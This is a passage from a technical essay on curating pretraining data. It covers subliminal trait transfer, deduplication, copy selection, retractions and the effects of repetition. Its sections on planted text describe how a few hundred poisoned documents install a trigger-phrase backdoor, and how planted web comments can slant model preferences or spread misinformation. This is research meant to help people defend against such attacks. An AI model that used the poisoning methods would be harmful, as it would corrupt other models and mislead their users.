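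Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4 percent. The rate fell to 12.9 percent when the testers left out the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during fine-tuning. A preference for dolphins did not transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, so they call it an artifact of that method. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found transfer with all weights updated, but in a much smaller model.

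Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model passed traits to a student through number lists only when the two shared a base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to accidental connections among a model's weights. These connections cause a teacher's fondness for wolves to slightly shift the numbers it produces. A student with the same connections can match those numbers by acquiring the same fondness. A student that started from different random weights would change in some other way when trained on the same numbers.

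Tang and colleagues tested this condition on Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They counted transfer as clear if a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
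| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not necessary, but it makes transfer far stronger. Pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage, however, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as some companies do when they train a small model from a large one.

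The team also found that several published models described as having different starting weights actually shared the same ones, so it had to train replacements. If it had trusted the published description, it would have mistaken transfer between models with the same starting weights for transfer between unrelated models.

A content filter can't catch subliminal learning because no single document has anything wrong with it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's numbers with random ones drawn at the same overall frequencies. These random lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models, though only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. To catch this, a filter would have to detect that some numbers were slightly too common across thousands of lists and identify what that pattern meant.

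A record of which model generated the lists would let the builder see that the teacher is a close relative of the model in training, and remove everything the teacher wrote if somebody later found a flaw in it. The record should include the teacher's instructions and any fine-tuning as well as its name, because the same model produces harmless lists without the wolf instruction. Testing the student only for the teacher's known traits may not be enough, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire related traits.

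Nief and Tang mostly studied fondness for animals, with a few tests on other preferences such as trees, so their results are weak evidence about whether a teacher's dishonesty would spread as easily. The results also don't show how much transfer to expect from ordinary web pages, where text from many models is mixed with human writing.

### Planted text

Anyone who wants to influence future models can put text online and wait for crawlers to collect it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text this would take. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, most of them on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, while 100 were not. In the largest model's corpus,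 these documents made up 0.00016 percent of the tokens. Larger corpora did not weaken the effect, so a builder can't assume that a tiny share of bad text is harmless.

Training a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase is probably easier than planting a false belief, because nothing else in the corpus contradicts the gibberish. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents about 40 false facts. The rate of belief was 8 percent with one document per fact, 28 percent with 100, and only 32 percent with 500.

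In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in the Pile with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard medical benchmarks. Secondhand accounts differ on the size of the harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers, while TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information. Both may be right, since the first figure is an increase and the second is a share of all answers, but training on the two summaries would not enable a model to determine whether they are.

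Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm. It doesn't require knowing where the training text came from, but it works only in subjects where someone has already compiled the correct facts.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines text that outsiders add to other people's web pages, such as readers' comments. It estimates that 0.13 percent of crawled pages could carry a planted comment through extraction and filtering into a corpus. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Removing duplicate documents made no difference. When a language model rewrote the text, about two-thirds of the planted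 claims survived, but without the wording that might have identified them.

Graf and colleagues measured the effect on models by planting short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The percentages below show how often their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favored company on new questions.

| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
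|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. This is reassuring about slanted opinions, but the largest model tested is small by current standards.

Ordinary provenance records would not identify these comments, because the recorded web address identifies the site, which may be respectable, and not the stranger who wrote the comment. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately during text extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing successive crawls of a page to see what visitors have added.

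Auditors have also checked public chatbots for planted claims. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives spread by the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, according to the AI Incident Database. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network's 150 sites only republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A builder who traced the lineage of this text would therefore find far fewer publishers than one who counted web addresses.

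Researchers dispute what the audit showed. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, so its 33 percent figure doesn't measure how often people encounter them in ordinary use. It also doesn't establish that the claims came from training text, since some chatbots search the web before they answer. A competing explanation is a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little. Lawfare describes how repeated claims can fill such a void, and how AI systems then reinforce them by summarizing the available pages. If data voids are the main cause, cleaning the training corpus will help less than improving search results or reporting more on the neglected subjects.

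### Retracted papers

A retracted paper usually enters a corpus by the same route as any other paper, and its provenance looks excellent because a journal published it. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed studies, 30 times each. Journals had retracted these studies, or the studies had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received high ratings. When the team asked about individual statements that other researchers had long since disproved, the chatbot judged them true in well over half of cases, according to Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*.

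The model may have lacked information about the retractions, or it may have had the information and left it out. In another test, researchers asked 21 chatbots about retractions directly. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers they saw, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. They also wrongly labeled about 4.5 percent of valid papers as retracted, and almost 18 percent of the valid papers by Joachim Boldt, an anesthesiologist with many retractions. The difference suggests that the labels depended partly on who wrote the paper. By contrast, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) found only a small chance that models would discount valid studies.

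The way journals publish retractions helps explain these failures. A journal typically posts the notice on a separate page and marks its own copy of the paper. This leaves unchanged any preprints, repository copies and downloaded files, as well as news stories and summaries that reported the finding, as in the Norvale example. During corpus processing, text extraction may drop the "retracted" banner, and deduplication may discard the marked copy and keep an unmarked one. As a result, the training data may contain the finding dozens of times and the notice once, in a document that doesn't explain what was wrong.

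A builder can compare the identifiers of papers in the corpus with public lists of retractions. This catches the journal's version and any copy that kept its identifier, but not a newspaper story about the findings that lacks the identifier. The builder also has to repeat the comparison for each new model, because journals retract some papers years after publication. Deleting every match may not be the best response, because users can't get a warning about a retracted paper from a model that was never trained on it. Training on the paper with the retraction notice attached at least gives the model a chance to learn both.

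### Dates, allow-lists, signatures and detectors

A date cut-off is the most dependable way to exclude machine-written text. If Common Crawl stored a page in 2021, ChatGPT did not write it. The crawl date is better evidence than the date shown on the page, because a site owner can rewrite an old article without changing its date. Visokay and colleagues ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 pages crawled before 2022, and it flagged two. Some companies buy books printed before 2022 for the same reason. But a model trained only on such text would have no information about later events, including corrections and retractions. A cut-off also does not remove older propaganda.

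Allow-lists, which admit only approved sites, take advantage of the fact that machine-written text is more common on some sites than others. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found it on 5.8 percent of .gov pages and 6.1 percent of .edu pages, compared with 29.5 percent of .com pages. The share was 11.6 percent on the sites that other important sites link to most, and 27.5 percent on those at the edge of the web. However, the first group supplies only 2.7 percent of pages, and it includes platforms such as WordPress.org and Wix that host other people's writing. An approved site can also carry retracted papers and strangers' comments.

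Publishers can attach a signed content record, a cryptographic signature that covers a text and details such as its author and date. C2PA is an industry standard for such records, used mainly for images and video. A valid signature shows who vouches for a file and that nobody has altered it since it was signed. It doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that the text is true, and copying the words onto another page loses the signature. Signatures could help dataset builders recognize originals, but a missing signature means little because most web pages have none.

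Detectors work without cooperation from publishers, but they make many mistakes on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text on a benchmark. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. The next table applies these error rates to 1,000 pages of each kind from August 2026, and assumes that the detector catches 72 percent of machine-written text in both groups.

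| Pages | Machine-written, caught | Machine-written, missed | Human, wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 236 | 92 | 30 |
| English and another language | 145 | 57 | 227 |

Screening the English pages would cut the machine-written share from about 33 percent to about 13 percent. On the bilingual pages, screening would remove more human text than machine text. The false alarms also cluster on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacts to page templates, so a corpus builder could lose most of a good site. For pages without any English, Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of machine-written text on a benchmark. Pangram 4 caught 71 percent of the same texts, but its maker charges by the word, and a pretraining corpus contains trillions of words.

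## Finding copies and deciding which one to keep

After screening, many of the remaining pages are copies of one another. The corpus builder has to decide which texts count as copies and which copy to keep from each group. Published descriptions of pipelines usually cover the first decision in detail and the second in a sentence, although the second can determine whether a corpus contains an official report or someone's repost of it.

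### Identical documents and repeated passages

The method that takes the least compute gives each document a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same, and keeps one document per hash. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, went from 786 million documents to 111 million this way. The method doesn't remove a repost with a new date in its header, because the changed text has a different hash.

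A suffix array finds passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. It lists every starting position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Two copies of a passage start with the same characters, so they end up close together in the list, and a program only has to compare neighbors. For Olmo 3, AI2 searched for repeated stretches of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words) and removed 14 percent of the remaining text. This search misses copies with a word changed every few lines, because they contain no identical stretch that long.

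Sorting a whole web corpus as one list is expensive, so builders divide it into shards and search each one separately. Copies in different shards never meet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, work out the consequences for a pipeline that deletes every copy sharing a shard with another. If $C$ copies fall at random into $N$ shards, the expected fraction that survives is

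$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1}$$

With 57 shards, 98 percent of the copies remain if a passage occurs twice, and 17 percent remain if it occurs 100 times. The number of copies in the training text therefore depends partly on how the builder divided the computing work.

This kind of deletion can also damage the original. According to the main text of *Olmo 3*, at least one occurrence of each repeated passage stays in the corpus, but the appendix describes removing every occurrence. If the appendix is right, a study's abstract that also appears on a library's page could be deleted from both the study and the page.

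### Near-copies

MinHash finds documents that share most of their wording. A program breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity $s$ of two documents is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either.

Computing $s$ for every pair in a corpus of ten billion documents would take about $5 \times 10^{19}$ comparisons, so the program uses short signatures instead. A hash function assigns each shingle a number that is effectively random, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every distinct shingle in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability $s$. Repeating this with 112 hash functions gives each document a signature of 112 numbers.

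FineWeb and its multilingual successor FineWeb2 split the signature into 14 bands of 8 numbers. Two documents form a pair if they agree on all eight numbers in at least one band. They agree on a given band with probability $s^8$ and on none of the 14 with probability $(1 - s^8)^{14}$, so the program pairs them with probability

$$1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

At $s = 0.75$, $s^8$ is about 0.10 and the chance of a match is 0.77. At $s = 0.80$, $s^8$ is about 0.17 and the chance is 0.92.

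Longer bands make accidental matches rarer, and adding bands gives real copies more chances to match. The table applies the same formula to FineWeb's setting and three others, from Olmo 3, *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

| Corpus | Bands × numbers per band | $s$ = 0.6 | $s$ = 0.7 | $s$ = 0.75 | $s$ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 14 × 8 | 21% | 56% | 77% | 92% |
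| Olmo 3 | 26 × 11 | 9% | 41% | 67% | 90% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 20 × 13 | 3% | 18% | 38% | 68% |
| RefinedWeb | 450 × 20 | 2% | 30% | 76% | 99% |

FineWeb's setting matches about a fifth of document pairs that are only 60 percent similar. Nemotron-CC-Math's setting nearly eliminates those matches but misses a third of pairs that are 80 percent similar, its nominal target. RefinedWeb's setting is much better at separating the 80 percent pairs from the 60 percent pairs, but it requires 9,000 hashes per document.

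Using loose bands and then checking each candidate pair takes less compute. AI2 computed the actual similarity of its web documents, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check based on edit distance. Such a check removes false matches but can't recover pairs that the bands missed.

MinHash is also sensitive to length. Changing one word alters up to five shingles, so three scattered changes can lower the similarity of two identical 100-word texts to 0.73, but two 1,000-word texts would still have a similarity of 0.97. If a 1,200-word article quotes a whole 300-word press release, their similarity is about 0.25, and FineWeb's setting would detect about one such pair in 5,000. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, MinHash removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. In a later test of 2,944 sampled documents, 6 percent had at least half of their text elsewhere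 in the corpus.

Clustering can join dissimilar documents. If A matches B and B matches C, RefinedWeb's procedure puts all three in one cluster. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, reports that small clusters are typically successive versions of one page, such as a staff list. The 2014 and 2024 lists may share few names, but the yearly versions between them can link them into one cluster, so that only one list stays in the corpus.

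### Copies in meaning

The four Norvale pages share a claim but almost no wording, so linking them requires embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A program treats two texts as copies if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a threshold.

The similarity threshold for treating two texts as copies is hard to set. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a project on checking claims, used 0.70 after finding that MinHash missed paraphrases. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) used 0.75 for mathematical problems, to balance wrongly removing distinct problems against missing reworded copies. *CuraWeb* adds up evidence from several similar documents before discarding one, to limit false matches.

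False matches can be serious in factual text because deleting a supposed copy can discard independent evidence. For example, reports on two separate heating surveys may well have closer vectors than a report and its one-line summary. Comparing vectors can also miss a claim copied into a long document. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) represents a document by the average vector of its 512-token chunks, which a single copied claim barely changes.

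Copies that keep a text's meaning but change its wording may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compared how training on a document and training on an altered version of it, such as a translation, would change a model's weights. The changes were more alike in larger and stronger models, so a translation that is almost new text to a small model may act more like a repeat in a large one. Given the risk of false matches, a builder interested in lineage would do better to use embeddings to link matching pages than to decide which pages to delete.

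### Removing documents or passages

Wang and colleagues, who work at Tencent, tested whether it is better to remove whole documents or only repeated passages. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a 6.28-trillion-token selection of educational web pages, and trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on 295 billion tokens from each version. Their own method cuts text into chunks at line and sentence ends, counts each chunk across the whole corpus, and sets the number of copies to keep at

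$$T = \left\lceil 1 + \left(C\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{C-1} - 1\right)\alpha \right\rceil$$

Here $C$ is the number of copies, $N$ is now a setting (33.3), and $\alpha$ falls steadily from 1 for the shortest chunks to 0 at 512 characters. For a 120-character sentence, the formula keeps 4 of 5 copies, 9 of 50, and 1 of 1,000. The program can keep more than this because it skips short deletions to avoid breaking up the text.

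| Deduplication | Factual questions | GSM8K | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 32.2 | 51.89 |
| Document-level MinHash | 52.8 | 29.7 | 51.51 |
| MinHash, then suffix array | 53.4 | 33.5 | 52.79 |
| MinHash, then one copy of each chunk | 50.8 | 34.4 | 52.14 |
| MinHash, then the formula | 53.5 | 33.5 | 52.90 |
| The formula alone | 52.5 | 36.2 | 52.92 |

The factual column averages Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two tests of general knowledge. MinHash removed 84 percent of the tokens and lowered the overall average by 0.38 points, mostly because of a drop on the GSM8K mathematics test, while the factual score rose slightly. Removing passages raised the average to about 52.9, but its 0.1-point lead over the suffix array is too small to mean much. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), removing passages also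 improved a 1-billion-parameter model's score, from 48.20 to 49.15.

Keeping just one copy of each chunk gave the lowest factual score. Wang and colleagues inspected the chunks and found a possible reason. The most frequent chunks were mainly menus, license notices and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs and quotations. Keeping one copy of every chunk therefore removes repetitions of facts as well as repeated menus.

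An earlier result may help explain why removing documents did so little. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that after deduplication across all crawls, the 10 percent of text that survived from a 2013 crawl was worse training material than the 90 percent removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to reappear in later crawls, so deleting their older copies leaves the junk behind. Wang's training runs also used less than 5 percent of the original 6.28 trillion tokens, so they included relatively few of the copies. A longer run might benefit more from MinHash.

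None of the eight tests would show whether the right copy survived. Before counting chunks, Wang's program replaces numbers in ordinary prose with placeholders so that pages built from one template match. A sentence giving Norvale's figure as 12 percent and the corrected sentence giving 9 percent would therefore count as the same chunk. The program keeps whichever copies come first by document ID, so it could delete the correction.

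### Which copy survives

Many pipelines choose which copy to keep by crawl date. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) and *WanJuan-CC* (2024) favor the newest copy, as AI2 does for near-copies. In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 20 percent of pages collected around 2020 survived. AI2's rule may not keep the newest copy, because an earlier step keeps an arbitrary copy of each identical text. If two sites posted the same words, either site's address and crawl date could reach the next step.

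Other builders use different criteria. The K2-V2 team prefers documents from curated collections to web pages, and newer documents to older ones. Beam's developers rank documents by source and quality, with fixed rules for ties. The Wieszcz-XIX pipeline keeps the longest copy, which makes sense when some scans are incomplete. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) keeps one document per cluster and records the cluster's size, but doesn't explain how that document is chosen. It used Datatrove, which picks at random by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese. With random selection, an original with 40 reposts has a 1 in 41 chance of being kept.

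The original can therefore easily disappear while a scraped copy stays. Suppose a local news portal reposts Norvale's official report in full before the office corrects it. These three invented pages are similar enough to form a cluster:

| Page | First crawl | Last crawl | Words | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics office, uncorrected | March 2021 | August 2021 | 640 | 12 percent |
| Statistics office, corrected | October 2021 | February 2023 | 655 | 9 percent |
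| News portal's repost | April 2021 | November 2024 | 710 | 12 percent |

Choosing the newest crawl keeps the portal's page. Choosing the longest copy does too, because the portal adds menus and readers' comments. Choosing the earliest crawl keeps the office's own mistake. The builder can reliably keep the correct figure only by first identifying the site where the text originated and then taking that site's latest version.

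The bias toward copies gets worse when publishers block crawlers. If the statistics office blocked them in 2023, its last crawl date would stay fixed while the portal's kept advancing. Each new corpus built by the newest-copy rule would then contain the portal's version, even though the office's page was still in the archive.

When copies are nearly word-for-word the same, the choice of which to keep probably has little direct effect on what a model learns in ordinary pretraining. The choice matters more when one version has a correction or retraction banner that another lacks. It also determines which address and date go into the corpus, and if either is wrong, later steps that rely on it will repeat the error.

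### Working out who copied whom

Publication dates are the obvious evidence of which copy came first, but many pages have none, and some sites show the date of the latest update instead. The first crawl date shows that a text existed by then, but not when it first appeared. A crawler may visit a busy portal daily and a town's statistics page twice a year, and so find the copy on the portal before the original.

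Some pages contain a canonical link, a tag in the HTML that gives the preferred address for the content. An honest republisher can use it to point to the original, but a scraper can list its own page instead, and many sites generate the tag automatically for every page. A builder has to read the tag from the raw HTML.

Citations can show which text came from which, even when the wording has changed. If the Norvale blogger links to the newspaper, and the newspaper links to the official report, the builder can follow the links back to the report. But many copies cite nothing, and some writers cite the original study after reading only a news story about it. If the builder stopped at the newspaper, a derivative source would also look like the origin.

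Scholars who reconstruct the history of manuscripts rely on shared errors. Two scribes are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently, so manuscripts that share one probably descend from a common ancestor. The same reasoning applies to web pages. Norvale's blog post and the machine rewrite both turn 12 percent into "one in eight", which suggests they belong to the same branch. The error alone doesn't show which came first. If a sentence is complete on one page but missing a line on the other, the complete page is more likely to be the source.

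Corrections can mislead this method. After the statistics office changes its figure to 9 percent, the newspaper and the portal share an error that no longer appears on the official page. A program might attribute both to another source, even though they copied the office's earlier version. The method can also be misled when independent writers make the same common mistake, or when a writer combines two sources and leaves traces of both.

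No single clue is reliable, so a builder should combine them and mark the origin as unknown when they conflict. An official address is good evidence when the earliest crawl and other pages' citations point to the same copy. An early crawl date alone is weak evidence, especially when the copies' dates are only days apart.

### What to record for each cluster

For every cluster, the builder should store its size, the addresses of all its members, and their publication and crawl dates where known. Size should include the number of different sites as well as the number of crawled pages, because a crawler may fetch the same page 50 times even if nobody has reposted it. The builder should also record each member's similarity to the surviving copy, the method that matched them, and the reason for keeping that copy. "Newest crawl" and "identified as the original publisher" are both useful reasons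 to record, but later users should trust them to very different degrees.

The cluster record should also include all of a document's identifiers. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) notes that one document can have several DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to papers. If the surviving copy has one DOI and a retraction list uses another, the builder will find the match only if the record contains both.

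Some projects already keep much of this information. RefinedGAW stores the addresses, crawl times and number of captures for every unique text, along with links to different versions found at the same address. Fine PT-PT Web adapted Datatrove so that users can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster. They can then change the rule for choosing which copy to keep without searching for duplicates again.

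Storing a record of every removed copy seems manageable. AI2 removed about 29 billion web documents from Olmo 3's pool during deduplication. If each record used 150 bytes for an address and a few dates, the records would take about 4.4 terabytes before compression, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text that remained.

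## Deciding how often a text or a fact should repeat

After removing copies, the corpus builder still has to decide how many times to train the model on each remaining document. Repeating a text wastes training and makes the model more likely to reproduce it word for word. But models recall a fact better the more often it occurs, so removing every repetition may make the model less accurate.

In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing exact and near copies from training text made training more efficient and reduced word-for-word recitation. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later showed that this memorization increases with the number of copies and the size of the model. But a 2023 study led by Nikhil Kandpal found that models did poorly on facts that few training documents covered. The study estimated how often each fact occurred from how often documents mentioned the people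 or things involved. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) notes that this may overcount, because a page can mention a person without stating the fact.

### The cost of repeated text

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) kept the amount of repeated text fixed and changed only how many times each repeated document appeared. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages. In each run with repeats, 90 percent of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10 percent came from a smaller pool that appeared many times. That 10 percent could be 1 percent of the corpus shown ten times or 0.01 percent shown 1,000 times.

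The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The smallest model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token pool, and the largest with about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token pool. The worst settings raised the models' loss, a measure of error in predicting new text, by 1.0 to 4.2 percent.

That increase matters because lowering the loss by a few percent takes a lot of extra compute. On the curve the researchers fitted to runs without repeats, cutting the largest model's compute by a third raises its loss by only about 2.6 percent. At its worst repeat count, this model therefore did no better than a run without repeats that used 67 percent of the compute. The smallest model's worst run matched one without repeats that used 81 percent of the compute.

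A simple statistical model suggests why an intermediate number of repeats does the most harm. Repeating a large pool of text a few times gives it little extra weight. Repeating a tiny pool thousands of times gives it a lot of weight, but the language model can memorize it without much effect on anything else. A pool between these extremes is large enough to distort what the language model learns and too large to memorize harmlessly. A larger language model can memorize more, which fits the worst case's shift toward larger pools and fewer repeats.

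Chudnovsky and colleagues fit the worst repeat count with a formula:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = 2.31 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. It gives about 8 repeats for a model with 7 billion parameters, but that is 20 times larger than any model they trained. Above about 60 billion parameters the formula gives less than one repeat, which makes no sense, and they warn against using it as an exact prediction for very large models. They also ran each setting only once, repeated only whole documents word for word, and didn't test factual knowledge.

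A few repeats do much less harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, repeated the whole corpus and calculated the value of a repeated token as

$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $D$ is the total including repeats, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. If two passes over 1 billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. In models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to 0.5 after four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

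Showing the model each part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the same repeats over the whole training run. Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents also raised the loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the harm from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats, though the model keeps learning something from them.

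Builders often choose repeat counts by testing small models, which can mislead them. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed 100 million tokens from a scarce source with general web text, keeping the scarce source at 80 percent of the training tokens. On the Proof-Pile-2 collection, a model with 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes clearly beat both 4 and 16. At that size, the best counts tested for PubMed, a medical source, and Caselaw, a collection of legal text, were 8 and 12 respectively. Reusing the best count from an 80-million-parameter model would have been worse for both. A builder might repeat sources like these to increase the share of originals, and could easily repeat them too often.

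### Repeats in other words

Deduplication by wording leaves paraphrases and translations in the corpus. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* found that these change a strong model's weights in much the same way as the original text. To explain this, it divides a document's effect on the weights into a part common to all documents, a part that depends on meaning, and a part that depends on wording. A weak model responds mostly to wording, so a French translation affects it much as new text would. In a stronger model, the part that depends on meaning is larger, so the translation acts more like a repeat of the original.

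The paper estimates how many independent documents a corpus is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

where $n$ is the number of documents, $K$ is the number of different meanings among them, and $\rho$ is the share of the document-specific effect that comes from meaning. Suppose 1,000 documents express 100 meanings. If $\rho$ is 0.1, they are worth about 500 independent documents. If $\rho$ is 0.9, they are worth about 100. The same corpus can therefore be fairly varied for one model and highly repetitive for another.

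To measure how often documents have similar meanings, the researchers computed embeddings for 192 million documents from a deduplicated educational web corpus. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbor. Similarity rose predictably with sample size up to about a million documents, but much faster above 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of the size. Doubling the number of tokens in a large corpus may therefore add much less than double the content, especially if the added text is synthetic.

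The researchers lacked the computing power to train models large enough to treat paraphrases as repeats, so they trained models of up to 344 million parameters on exact repeats, which they call a worst-case substitute for paraphrases. Limiting the number of different documents did little harm to the smaller models but increasingly hurt the larger ones. Whether paraphrases do comparable harm in a large model remains untested.

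### How many exposures a fact needs

A model usually needs many exposures to learn a fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* added invented facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and leveled off at around 1,000. Larger models probably need fewer exposures, since *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall improves with both model size and how often a topic appears.

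These numbers don't necessarily conflict with Chudnovsky's results, in which a model of almost the same size did worst with 155 repeats, because a fact can occur in hundreds of different documents without any of them repeating. Chudnovsky and colleagues also devoted a tenth of all training to repeated documents, whereas a few hundred sentences about one fact take up almost none of it.

Varied wording seems to teach facts better than repetition does. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact after fine-tuning only if they had seen it in several sentence patterns during pretraining. More paraphrases improved recall considerably. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters often gave only roughly correct answers after training on repeated statements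 of a fact. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. The weakness showed up on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with another, and models trained on varied examples did better on these.

Repeating the same documents can reduce factual recall even while the training loss improves. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained for 100 passes on documents about particular people, places and things. Its error in predicting those documents fell and then leveled off. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, which a builder watching only the training loss would have missed. The researchers trained a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, so recall may peak after a different number of passes in ordinary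 pretraining.

### The monofact bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give a theoretical reason to care about facts that occur only once. The monofact rate is the number of such facts divided by the number of factual statements in the training sample. Their theorem states that a model's hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus the model's miscalibration, less two terms that are usually small. In symbols, with at least 99 percent probability,

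$$h \ge m - c - 300\,\frac{T}{F} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $h$ is the hallucination rate, $m$ is the monofact rate and $c$ is the miscalibration. $T$ is the number of true facts of the relevant kind, $F$ is the number of plausible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training statements.

The argument starts with an estimate that Alan Turing developed with I. J. Good. If the training statements are put in random order, the last one contains a new fact only if that fact occurs exactly once in the whole sample. The chance of this is the monofact rate, so about the same share of future statements should contain facts that are missing from the training text. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements roughly that much probability. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so most of the unseen statements it generates will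 be false.

Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, whereas the calibration described in the first section concerns its confidence in an answer. Suppose a model generates each statement in some group with a probability of one in a million. It is calibrated on that group if the average frequency of those statements in real text is also one in a million.

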